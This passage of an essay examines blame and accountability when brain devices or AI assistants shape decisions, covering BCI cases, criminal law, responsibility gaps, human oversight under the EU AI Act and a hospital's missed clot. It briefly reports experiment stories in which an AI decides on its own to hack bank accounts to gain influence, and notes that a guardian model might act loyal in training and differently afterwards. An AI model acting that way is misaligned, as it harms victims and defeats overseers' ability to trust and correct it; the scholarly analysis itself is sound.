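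A person may also be to blame for ignoring a device's warning. *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation* (Ligthart, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2021) quotes an argument by Philipp Kellmeyer and others about epilepsy devices. If a device acts without involving the patient, the patient may bear some responsibility for agreeing to it but is not accountable for a particular seizure. If the device displays a level of risk, a patient who sees a high forecast and drives anyway may be accountable for the crash. This assumes the forecasts are useful. A device that beeps all day, as one Australian patient's seemed to, gives its user little reason to stay at home on any particular day.

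Rainey (2024), in *An Anticipatory Approach to Ethico-Legal Implications of Future Neurotechnology*, imagines a court case between two drivers who collided while wearing consumer devices meant to improve concentration. Both say they can't be at fault. Smith says his device made him an especially careful driver, and Jones says his was controlling his brain. Rainey points out that after deciding to wear the device, neither man had any say in when or how strongly it stimulated him.

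Neither argument is enough by itself. Smith could have concentrated hard and still driven too fast. Jones chose to wear the device while driving, and if he doubted he would be in control, he had reason to leave it at home. Either man might have a partial excuse if he had reasonably believed a manufacturer's false advertising. The court would need to know what the device usually did, what each man had reason to expect, and how each of them drove.

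### Acts through a brain-computer interface

A stimulator can affect what a person decides, whereas problems with a BCI usually arise after the decision, or because the device acts before the person has made one. Rainey and colleagues describe Bob, who moves a robotic arm by vividly imagining the movement he wants. During an argument the arm punches Alex, and Bob says he didn't intend it.

Bob's denial is more believable than Sam's. He may have pictured the punch without deciding to throw it, or the software may have mistaken some other brain signal for a command. People can imagine moving an ordinary arm without moving it, because a further step separates imagining from doing. Rainey and colleagues call this step the "I" factor and note that nobody knows exactly what it is in the brain. They conclude that engineers can't build a device that always waits for it, so even an expert user will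 never have complete control.

They still think we should mostly treat acts performed through a BCI like ordinary acts. But BCIs take a long time to master, brain activity can trigger them involuntarily, their software partly determines the result, and the outcome isn't always predictable. These limits on control reduce a user's blame for a particular accident, but a user who knows that accidents are likely may be reckless to use the device at all.

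Rainey and colleagues distinguish necessary from recreational use of a device. In their example, Nina depends on a wheelchair controlled by a brain-computer interface, while Rick uses one for fun. If each accidentally hits a bystander, Rick is more to blame. Nina may not be to blame at all if the device malfunctioned or responded too slowly when she tried to stop, but she may be if she failed to consider the chance of hitting someone. Rainey and colleagues want others to make a reasonable adjustment for her, as employers in Britain must for disabled workers.

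This seems fair, but Nina and Rick may have exactly the same control at the moment of the accident. The difference is that Nina had a good reason for her earlier choice to use the chair. The argument is therefore a form of tracing, and it shouldn't apply to Rick if he had been practicing in an empty parking lot and a bystander had climbed over the fence.

Rainey and colleagues say that one thing to establish in Bob's case is whether the device decoded his brain activity as he intended. In *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces* (2024), Charles Rathkopf argues that it is confused to require an answer about decoding before assessing blame. He thinks we should treat a BCI like any other complex tool when assessing blame.

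Varying Bob's case suggests that Rathkopf is at least partly right.

| What Bob did | What the device did | Is Bob to blame for the punch? |
|---|---|---|
| Decided to punch Alex now | Read this correctly | Yes |
| Tried to wave | Mistook it for a punch | No, unless he knew such errors were likely and stood too close |
| Imagined a punch without deciding on one | Read the imagined movement correctly | Only if he should have foreseen that imagining it could set off the arm |
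| Planned to punch Alex tomorrow | Took the plan for a command | For the plan, and perhaps for carelessness |

In the third row, Bob may not be to blame even though the device worked exactly as designed. Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, argues that certain BCI movements would count as both voluntary and unintentional under some theories of action, which fits this row well. In the second row, Bob may be to blame even though the device made a mistake. So correct decoding is neither necessary nor sufficient for blame. Blame depends on what Bob was trying to do and what risks he should have known about, just as it would if he had been using a crane.

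However, decoding can still be important evidence. *Doing Things with Thoughts* (Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues, 2018) explains why a BCI isn't simply another tool. A crane operator moves levers by hand, so a witness can report what the operator did even if the crane then malfunctioned. Bob makes no movement apart from the arm's, so the only other evidence of what he tried to do is his own testimony and the recorded brain signals, and an investigator needs to know how reliably the device interprets those signals. Rathkopf's argument concerns what makes Bob blameworthy, while Rainey and colleagues' list is more useful for finding out whether he was.

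The last row of the table comes from Miller's *BCI-Mediated Behavior, Moral Luck, and Punishment*. Someone with a working arm who plans to punch a colleague tomorrow may change his mind overnight. A BCI user with the same plan could lose that chance if the device acted on it at once. In *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Miller looks for a way to avoid concluding that BCI users sometimes deserve more blame and punishment because of such bad luck. One answer is to blame the user for making the plan and for any carelessness, but not for carrying it out, since he never decided it was time to act.

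The software in a speech device may also contribute some of the content. Maslen and Rainey (2020) note in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* that language models used in decoding shape what a user "says" in ways the user can't control. If such a device turned a mild complaint into an insult, the speaker would have an excuse that Bradford Smith lacks when he approves a chatbot's draft. Rainey and colleagues suggest letting users hear a sentence privately before the device says it aloud. That would restore much of their responsibility along with their control, but slow down conversation. The researchers doubt that a similar check would work for a robotic arm, which may need to move quickly.

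Steinert and colleagues argue that the power to stop a device, which they call veto control, isn't enough to make a movement the user's action. They would require that the user either started the movement or could influence its course. A user who had time to stop a harmful movement but let it continue might still be responsible for an omission, or failure to act.

### Criminal law

Criminal liability usually requires an act as well as blame, and using a BCI may not count as an act. Steinert and colleagues report that the US Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, defines an act as a bodily movement. German legal scholars use a similar definition. Read literally, these definitions mean that someone who lay completely still and used a BCI to fly a drone into a crowd would have committed no act. Courts can't easily broaden the definition, because people can't be punished for something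 the law didn't already prohibit.

Prosecutors would have some ways around this. Steinert and colleagues think a court might count the movement of a prosthetic arm as bodily, but not the movement of a machine in another building. Prosecutors might also rely on an omission, if the user could have stopped the device, or on negligence, if the user should have foreseen the harm when they started using it, although neither omission nor negligence describes a deliberate attack well.

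Steinert and colleagues therefore consider extending the definition to mental acts that produce an effect in the outside world. But this could threaten freedom of thought. They imagine someone who has sexual thoughts about another person, and the other person knows about the thoughts and is distressed. The distress is an effect in the outside world, so the extended definition would cover the thoughts. A narrower definition, limited to mental acts performed to operate a device, would cover the drone but not the thoughts. It also would not cover Bob if he only imagined the punch, which is probably the right result for intentional crimes.

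DBS patients move their own bodies, so they raise different issues. If a stimulator made a patient's arm jerk and hit a nurse, the movement would be involuntary, like a convulsion, and would not count as a criminal act. Lawyers in English-speaking countries call this defense automatism. A manic patient moves on purpose, so he would have to plead insanity instead.

The result might then depend on where he was tried. The English M'Naghten rules excuse a defendant only if a "disease of the mind" kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. The Model Penal Code also excuses someone who substantially lacked the capacity to obey the law because of a mental disease or defect. A manic patient who knew that stealing was wrong but could hardly resist would have a defense under the Code but not under the English rules.

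Ligthart and colleagues analyze another hypothetical case, a harder one. A court convicts P of sexually abusing a child and offers him a closed-loop device that detects sexual arousal and suppresses it. The device works for four years, but then fails to detect his arousal while he is waiting to pay for groceries, and he touches a child.

P might argue that the device's failure reduced his control. The prosecution could answer that it only returned him to his condition before the implant. If he had enough control then to be accountable, he also had enough in the shop. If he didn't, his disorder excuses him and the device's failure is irrelevant. Ligthart and colleagues offer P a better argument. After four years he reasonably relied on the device, so its sudden failure created a new difficulty because he couldn't predict how his own mind would behave. A man without a device would have known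 to avoid standing near children.

That argument has some force, but it explains P's arousal better than it explains why he touched the child. He still knew that touching the child was wrong, and nothing in the story suggests that he couldn't step away. His excuse would be stronger if the fault had sent erratic pulses into his brain. Ligthart and colleagues compare that kind of fault to the sudden onset of epilepsy and find it easier to classify as a mental impairment.

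P's consent to the device doesn't help the prosecution much. Ligthart and colleagues point out that an offender may agree to an implant out of desperation to avoid prison, and that consent is irrelevant if the court imposed the implant. They also doubt that a manufacturer would be easy to convict. To hold someone criminally liable for what another person or system did, a court may need to find that they could control that conduct and accepted that it would happen. Neither is easy to prove if the device's behavior developed through machine learning.

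No court appears to have decided whether a defendant was criminally responsible for an act that a brain stimulator or BCI influenced. The legal literature relies on invented defendants such as P. English cases about diabetes may be the nearest guide. The courts have treated confusion as insanity if untreated diabetes caused it, but as automatism if injected insulin did, because insulin comes from outside the body. The automatism defense can fail if the defendant should have foreseen the attack and neglected to eat, which is a form of tracing. An implant is a treatment like insulin, but it is inside the skull, so a judge could reasonably treat it as an internal or an external cause.

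### An adviser that changes beliefs

The physician's AI assistant never touches her brain, but some philosophers think this matters less than people assume. In the introduction to *Neuro-ProsthEthics*, Heinrichs (2024) discusses Neil Levy's proposal that the moral reasons for or against interfering with someone's external tools for thinking are on a par with those for interfering with the brain. Heinrichs adds that, even so, the two kinds of interference can differ morally, for instance because surgery is invasive.

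Roskies's conclusion supports limited parity between brain stimulation and AI assistants in assigning blame. If brain stimulation excuses people only through its effects on their capacities, an AI assistant could in principle excuse them in the same way, though in practice it seldom will. The physician still recognizes reasons and can act on them. If a nurse told her about the patient's swollen leg, she would order the scan. This makes her position very different from the manic patient's, even if both made decisions they would not have made without a device. She also signs the note with her own hand, which already counts as an act, and bad advice does not count as a disease of the mind.

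Her best excuse is that the software led her to believe heart failure was the likely diagnosis, and she treated the patient on that basis. If the software left out the entry about the clot and she had no reason to suspect a gap, she is no more to blame than someone misled by a forged laboratory report. But if she had read an audit showing that the filter often dropped such entries, she should have opened the full record.

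Tracing applies to her with few changes. When she signs, she may no longer be able to notice what the software has left out, but this inability could result from earlier choices, such as skipping the training or ignoring the audit. Continued learning causes the same difficulty as with implants. If the vendor changes the model overnight, her careful test of last month's version doesn't make the new errors foreseeable.

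The argument about bypassing applies only in part. De Marco and Mele are concerned with desires and values that a person acquires in ways that bypass her capacities for control. A filter that hides evidence also bypasses those capacities, but it usually changes a belief about one patient and leaves her values as they were, so she still wants to find the clot. When an entry is hidden, the ordinary excuse of ignorance is therefore enough, and she doesn't need a theory about manipulated values.

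Such a theory would matter if the software slowly changed what she cared about, for example by making her value short consultations over thorough ones. Sharp and Wasserman's requirement is easier to apply here than in surgery, because someone could show her how the software had influenced her and see whether she rejected the change. Mele's condition would almost never excuse her, because the change would be gradual, she would have had many chances to notice it, and nothing would prevent her from acting otherwise.

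*The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, 2024) discusses the view that a tool can be part of someone's mind. That view could make the doctor more blameworthy. If the software had the same standing as her memory, a dropped entry would be her own lapse, and we sometimes blame doctors for forgetting things they should have remembered. If the software was a separate adviser, she was misled. The second description fits better when the vendor chose what the filter would hide, because she could not have prevented that by paying more attention to her thinking.

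## Accountability of people who decide with AI

When a hospital finds a patient's clot a day late, the patient will want someone to explain what went wrong and put it right. The hospital can name that person without working out how much of the diagnosis came from the physician and how much from her software, because accountability depends on roles the hospital assigned before the patient arrived. It is harder to make sure that the people who must answer for a mistake could have done something about it.

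### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which blame seems appropriate but no one meets the conditions for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, in an argument about machines that keep learning after people start to use them. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for a machine's behavior only if they can predict it well enough and have the power to change it.
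2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so its maker can no longer predict what it will do.
3. Its operator can't predict this either, and often can't read the rules.
4. If the machine does harm because of something it learned, neither the maker nor the operator is responsible.

Matthias thought people would have to stop using such machines or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover them.

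The argument seems to require too much foresight before anyone can be held responsible. A software vendor can't know which entry its filter will drop from a particular patient's record, but it knows that filters sometimes drop important entries, and it can measure how often. Dog owners don't know whom their dog will bite, but we still expect them to use a leash. A gap in responsibility remains when everyone took reasonable care and the software failed in a way nobody had reason to expect. Medicine already has such cases. When a drug has a rare side effect that the trials missed, nobody may be to blame, but someone still has to warn other patients.

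In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) worry that AI agents act faster than people can intervene and through long chains that no one person controls. They think the word "autonomous" makes this worse. Engineers use it for a system that works without step-by-step instructions, while Kantian philosophers use it for a being that can give itself moral law. A company that blames a failure on its system's autonomy draws attention away from the people who set the objectives, granted the permissions and approved the deployment.

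They are right that such people nearly always exist. But someone can approve a deployment without foreseeing everything that follows, so this reply to Matthias works better for accountability than for blame. Whoever approved the deployment may have to answer for a failure without being to blame for it, just as a minister answers for a department's mistake.

Holding one party accountable also doesn't have to make another less accountable. The physician can owe the patient a full explanation of the diagnosis while the vendor owes the hospital a full explanation of the filter.

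### The moral crumple zone

Assigning accountability by role is dangerous because an institution can give the role to anyone. A hospital could solve its accountability problem on paper by adopting a one-line policy that the signing physician answers for everything the software does.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator, who had little control, similarly absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion was about pilot error, but the automation had also left the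 pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

A more recent example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit her while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company in 2019. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver does seem to have been at fault, so a person in a crumple zone need not be innocent. The complaint is that finding one person at fault can stop people from looking into whether others were too.

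The physician is an obvious person to hold accountable because she signed the note. But suppose the record has 400 entries. Skimming them at three seconds each would take 20 minutes, and she has perhaps ten for the whole visit. If the hospital holds her accountable for entries the filter dropped, it is asking her to guarantee something she has no time to check. It can still fairly hold her accountable for what she did with the patient during the visit.

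### Why a record of contributions is not enough

Ye argues that even a perfect log of who contributed what, kept by a hospital to avoid such unfairness, would not settle who is responsible. Ye uses the term "contribution dissolution" for collaborations in which human and AI contributions are so mixed that nobody can separate them by looking at the result. A log can show some of the influence each had, but whether that influence was legitimate, and who must answer for the outcome, depends on the duties that apply in that setting.

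Suppose, for example, that a log shows that the software proposed heart failure and a doctor accepted it after 40 seconds. If the doctor is a trainee whose supervisor signs every note, the supervisor has to answer for the diagnosis. If the doctor is the physician from the earlier examples, she has to answer for it herself, even though the log could be identical in both cases.

Ye is more concerned about "unowned judgment", a judgment shaped by AI that no person or institution is prepared to stand behind. Ye proposes choosing a few decisions as checkpoints, where a named person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for corrections. Nobody would have to keep every prompt and revision. Ye also wants workers to be able to disclose their use of AI without automatically losing credit, since otherwise they will hide it and their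 colleagues will never discuss which uses are acceptable.

Checkpoints seem a good idea, but people can pass them without having thought the decision through. In the choice-blindness experiments, people explained and endorsed choices they had never made. A physician who copied the software's top suggestion could do the same, especially if the software also gives her an explanation to repeat. A better test is to ask her for information that isn't on the screen, such as which finding would have changed her mind.

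Logs remain useful for repair. If a filter has started to drop nurses' entries, the hospital would use the log to find the other patients whose records the filter affected.

### How people assign blame

Patients, colleagues and jurors will form their own views about who was at fault, whatever the hospital's policy is. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, measured judgements of this kind in five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a short story in which a person and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how far each had caused the loss, how much each was to blame and how well each could have foreseen it. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each one's contribution.

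In the first experiment, a user asked the AI only to make money, and the AI chose to hack the accounts. On average, the 50 participants rated the AI 80 for causing the loss and 78 for blame, and rated the user 42 and 45. The second experiment varied how much the AI decided. When the user ordered the hacking, blame for the user rose to 87 and blame for the AI was 47. Yet these participants thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI. They must have based their blame on something other than the but-for test, probably on who had freely chosen the crime.

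Participants blamed the AI no more when it chose both the goal and the method than when it chose only the method. In the first story, it decided to accumulate money to gain influence over society, while in the second it picked a bad way to carry out a harmless request.

The third experiment swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instructions and the human followed them. Comparing it with the second experiment shows how much people blame a human and an AI for doing the same thing.

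| Role in the story | Blame if a human does it | Blame if an AI does it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Carries out an order to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Only asks for money | 50 | 26 |
| Decides to hack after being asked for money | 94 | 74 |

The human gets 20 to 40 points more in every row. This agrees with a 2021 study by Stuart and Kneer, cited by Carro and Lagnado, in which people blamed a robot less than a human for the same decision on a farm. But Carro and Lagnado also cite studies of self-driving cars in which people blamed the human less than the system, and a health care study in which people judged the two about equally. Earlier work with two human characters found that people see whoever carries out a harmful act as more of a cause than whoever ordered it. Here that pattern disappeared when an AI carried out a human's order, perhaps because participants thought that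 a human, unlike the AI, could have refused.

The last two experiments have more practical importance. In one, the story added a developer who had ignored or skipped safety tests. Participants judged the developer to be a major cause, and their ratings of the user fell, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In the other, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done exactly the same thing as in the undivided version. Participants seem to have divided the blame among the parties, even though they did not have a fixed amount to divide. A lawyer could take advantage of this by describing a product as one system or as several, depending on which helps the client.

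The group sizes in the second and third experiments don't quite add up in the published account, so small differences deserve little weight. A more important limitation is that the stories stated exactly who had decided what, which close coupling hides. None of them had a person review an AI's suggestion and sign it. The experiments do suggest that the physician should expect more blame than the software for the same mistake, and that she would be blamed less if the vendor's decisions were discussed.

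### Meaningful human control

If people's intuitions depend this much on how someone tells the story, an institution needs a standard for who is really in control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one that has become influential, especially in debates about autonomous weapons. They drew on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control, but applied it to a whole system of people and machines. Humans have meaningful control over such a system if it meets two conditions:

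- **Tracking.** The system's behavior responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. If those reasons or facts changed, its behavior would change too.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold that person responsible for them.

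Tracing in this sense is broader than tracing a drunk driver's blame back to the decision to drink, because it means looking for a suitable person anywhere in the system's history.

Neither condition requires someone to approve every action, and a physician who signs everything may still fail to satisfy either one. An automatic brake can satisfy both conditions even though it acts too quickly for the driver to stop it.

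Close coupling can help with tracking, since software that adapts to its user may come to reflect what she cares about. But suppose the physician's software shows nurses' entries near the bottom of her list for a month. She is busy and rarely opens them, so the software stops showing them. She can't open the hidden entries, and the software counts this as further evidence that she doesn't want them. It is now responding to the effects of its own earlier choices, although she never had a reason to ignore what nurses write.

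Tracking also depends on whose reasons count. The opioid alerts that Practice Fusion sold to a drug company tracked human reasons very well, but those reasons were the drug company's.

Tracing is difficult because the physician, who knows the patient, doesn't know how the filter works, and the vendor's engineers, who do, have never seen the patient. Each may also assume that the other is checking. As adaptation continues, any one person's understanding also goes out of date.

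A closely coupled system could still meet both conditions if someone outside the coupling regularly checked it. Baum and Laux recommend layered oversight when the person on the front line can't be fully independent. One person monitors individual decisions, another looks for patterns across many, and a third checks that everyone follows the rules. In the hospital, a clinical safety officer could test each new version of the filter on old cases with known diagnoses, and have the power to withdraw it. That officer could be the person whom tracing requires. With a closed-loop stimulator, the same role might go to a clinician who reviews the recordings and sets limits on the pulses, but only if the manufacturer explains how the device adapts.

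### The law in December 2026

The European Union has written a version of this idea into the AI Act's rule on human oversight, but the rule does not yet apply. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers, the companies that make high-risk AI systems, must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

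Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is a legal protection against moral crumple zones, because a hospital that assigns oversight to a physician without enough time or training could itself be breaking the law.

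In 2026 the European Union postponed these rules to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that medical devices belong to the later group, so the rules will probably apply to the physician's assistant from that date. One reason for the delay is a lack of technical standards. Only one of the expected standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, when the European Parliament last updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

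Once the rules apply, the provider and the hospital will have to answer to regulators if they break them. The physician has no comparable duty under either article. But Article 14 does not itself provide compensation for an injured patient, and the EU has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI, as Medsker and Virmani point out.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions, such as explicit consent. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, made it much harder for institutions to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision.

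The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) describes a lender that refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what it knew, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case pointed out that if only the lender had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it.

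The CJEU held that when a lender draws strongly on a credit score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, which the GDPR prohibits in principle. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. The court did not have to calculate what share of the lender's refusal was due to the score.

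It is unclear whether a ranked list of diagnoses would count in the same way. A hospital arguing that it doesn't would need more than its physicians' signatures to show that they don't draw strongly on the list. The European Commission later proposed loosening Article 22, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states left the proposal out.

Baum and Laux observe that the wording of Article 22 concerns whether a human took part in the decision, whereas Article 14 concerns whether the human could oversee it effectively. A person who approves everything could satisfy the wording of Article 22, so they think Article 14 may protect people better. The SCHUFA ruling narrows the difference, because under it, how much the human relied on the machine also matters.

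Courts have been less forgiving toward professionals who put their names to AI output, and lawyers provide the clearest examples. In *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One lawyer had used ChatGPT, and the other had signed the filing without reading the cases. The judge saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

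In June 2025 the High Court in London referred a solicitor to his regulator because 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had not used AI himself, but his client had done the research with AI tools. The court also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such mistakes. A month later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations. One was a senior lawyer who had neither used the AI nor checked the filing. The judge did not punish their firm, which had made reasonable efforts to prevent such misuse.

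In these cases the lawyers were held responsible for the citations because checking them was their job, regardless of who or what had written them. That was fair, since anyone can look up a court decision in a few minutes. The physician could not have found her software's omissions so easily, so a court should be careful about applying the same reasoning to her.

### Who answers for the missed clot

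Suppose the hospital investigates and finds that a nurse recorded swelling in the patient's left calf an hour before the visit, but the filter dropped the entry. When an engineer reruns the software with the entry included, it ranks a clot first. The vendor had changed the filter nine days before the visit and notified the hospital, which installed the update without testing it. Before the ranking appeared, the physician had typed "clot?" in her note. She then saw heart failure at the top of the list, found some swelling at the patient's ankles that could fit either diagnosis, and did not compare the calves.

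The missing entry and the incomplete examination were probably both but-for causes, since either the entry or a proper look at the legs would have led her to order a scan. The treatment served her own goal of helping the patient, but she had dropped her first suspicion after reading the list. She is to blame for not examining the calves of a patient she thought might have a clot, but not for the filter's omission, which she had no reason to suspect.

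| Who | What they must explain and correct | When they may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Why she gave up the idea of a clot and did not compare the calves | If a reasonably careful physician would have compared them |
| Hospital | Why it installed the update without testing it | If that was careless, or if it employs the physician and she was careless |
| Vendor | Why the new filter dropped the nurse's entry | If the software was defective, or if the contract makes the vendor liable |

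A patient who sues would probably get compensation most easily from the hospital, because employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence. By December 9, 2026, EU countries have to apply a new directive that treats software as a product, so a vendor can be liable for a dangerous defect in software it made, even if it was not careless. The directive covers only products sold or put into service after that date, so it may not help this patient.

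The court might eventually have to divide the cost between the hospital and the vendor, but it could use a simple convention such as equal shares. In many countries, the patient could receive full compensation before then.

Compensating one patient isn't enough. If the hospital treats 40 similar patients a day, the faulty filter had processed about 360 records by the time someone noticed. The hospital has to check those patients, and the vendor has to warn its other customers. The physician can do neither, so ending the inquiry once she is disciplined would leave the other patients at risk.

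The word "clot?" is the best evidence that the software influenced her, but it also makes her omission look worse, because someone who suspects a clot should look for one. If she had written nothing, she could have said that the idea never occurred to her. Her colleagues will notice this and may start leaving their notes blank or listing every possible diagnosis.

### Comparing the remedies

Hospitals and lawmakers could make such cases easier to resolve, or less common, in several ways.

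| Remedy | What it would reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a judgment before seeing advice | Whether the advice changed her mind | Time, and the temptation to write defensively |
| Logging what the assistant withheld | Omissions she could not have noticed | Storage, privacy risks and staff to review the log |
| Periodic work without the assistant | Lost skill and dependence | Worse care on those days, if the assistant is good |
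| A right to refuse the assistant | Where physicians distrust it, if they give reasons | Lost benefits, and delays |
| A duty of loyalty on the maker | Conflicts of interest | Legal disputes about whose interests count |

Recording a judgment first takes little time. At 30 seconds a patient, it would use 12 minutes of a shift with 24 patients. To encourage honest notes, the hospital could promise not to use them in disciplinary cases, although a court might still order it to hand them over. In the clot case, however, nobody can tell from the note why the ranking was wrong.

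A log of the entries the software withheld would explain that. The log could be short, because the medical record already contains the entries and the software would only have to save which ones it left out and which version of the filter it used. The hospital could then review the omissions in every case where the diagnosis turned out to be wrong, and in a random sample of the other cases. Ye warns that detailed records of how people work can be used for surveillance, and that workers may switch to private tools to avoid them. A log of the software's omissions carries less of that risk than a log of the physician's clicks.

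Periodic work without the assistant is the only remedy here that directly tests what she can still do alone. If the ranked list raises her accuracy by 6 percentage points, as in the earlier invented example, working without it for one patient in 20 would cause about 3 more mistakes for every 1,000 patients she sees. Simulated patients would avoid this harm but take up her time, and she might be more careful with them because she knew it was a test.

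The AI Act will require that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to disregard them. But a physician can make little use of that ability if she would then have 400 entries to read in ten minutes. A hospital that took the requirement seriously would give her a longer appointment or a simple way to search the record herself. It should also be suspicious if nobody ever refuses the software, because this could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody feels free to refuse it. The right to refuse would not have helped with the clot, since nothing on her screen looked wrong.

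A duty of loyalty would address the maker's motives rather than depend on what the user notices. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose such duties for AI models that interpret brain signals, arguing that users can't observe how the model reads their signals or correct it within milliseconds. The proposal draws on fiduciary law, which requires people such as doctors and lawyers to put the interests of those who depend on them first. The AI's duty of loyalty would include avoiding conflicts of interest and disclosing relevant facts. The AI would also have a duty of care, which includes protecting the user's ability to make informed decisions, and a duty to keep brain data confidential.

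In their design, one model decodes the signals and proposes actions, and a separate "guardian" model checks each proposal against the fiduciary rules and can block it. Experts such as ethicists and doctors would train the guardian by rating its decisions in simulated cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to look loyal during training and behave differently afterwards, and that it is hard to define a user's best interests without restricting the user's freedom. For patient X, the depressed woman whose stimulator made her euphoric, a guardian would have had to decide whether preventing a depressive episode was worth making her impulsive.

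A patient with a brain implant is both the user and the person the device is supposed to benefit. But when a physician uses an AI assistant, the patient is supposed to benefit and the hospital pays, so the law would have to specify whom the assistant must be loyal to. The patient seems the best choice, since the physician already owes the patient a similar duty. It would also make sense to place the duty on the company rather than on the guardian model, because nobody can sue a model.

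Such a duty would have made the sponsored opioid alerts a clear breach and might have required the vendor to disclose that its new filter gave less weight to nurses' entries. But a loyal company can still release a bad update. For an honest mistake like the missed clot, testing the update before installing it would probably have helped more than any of these remedies, and a log of withheld entries would have made the fault much easier to find.
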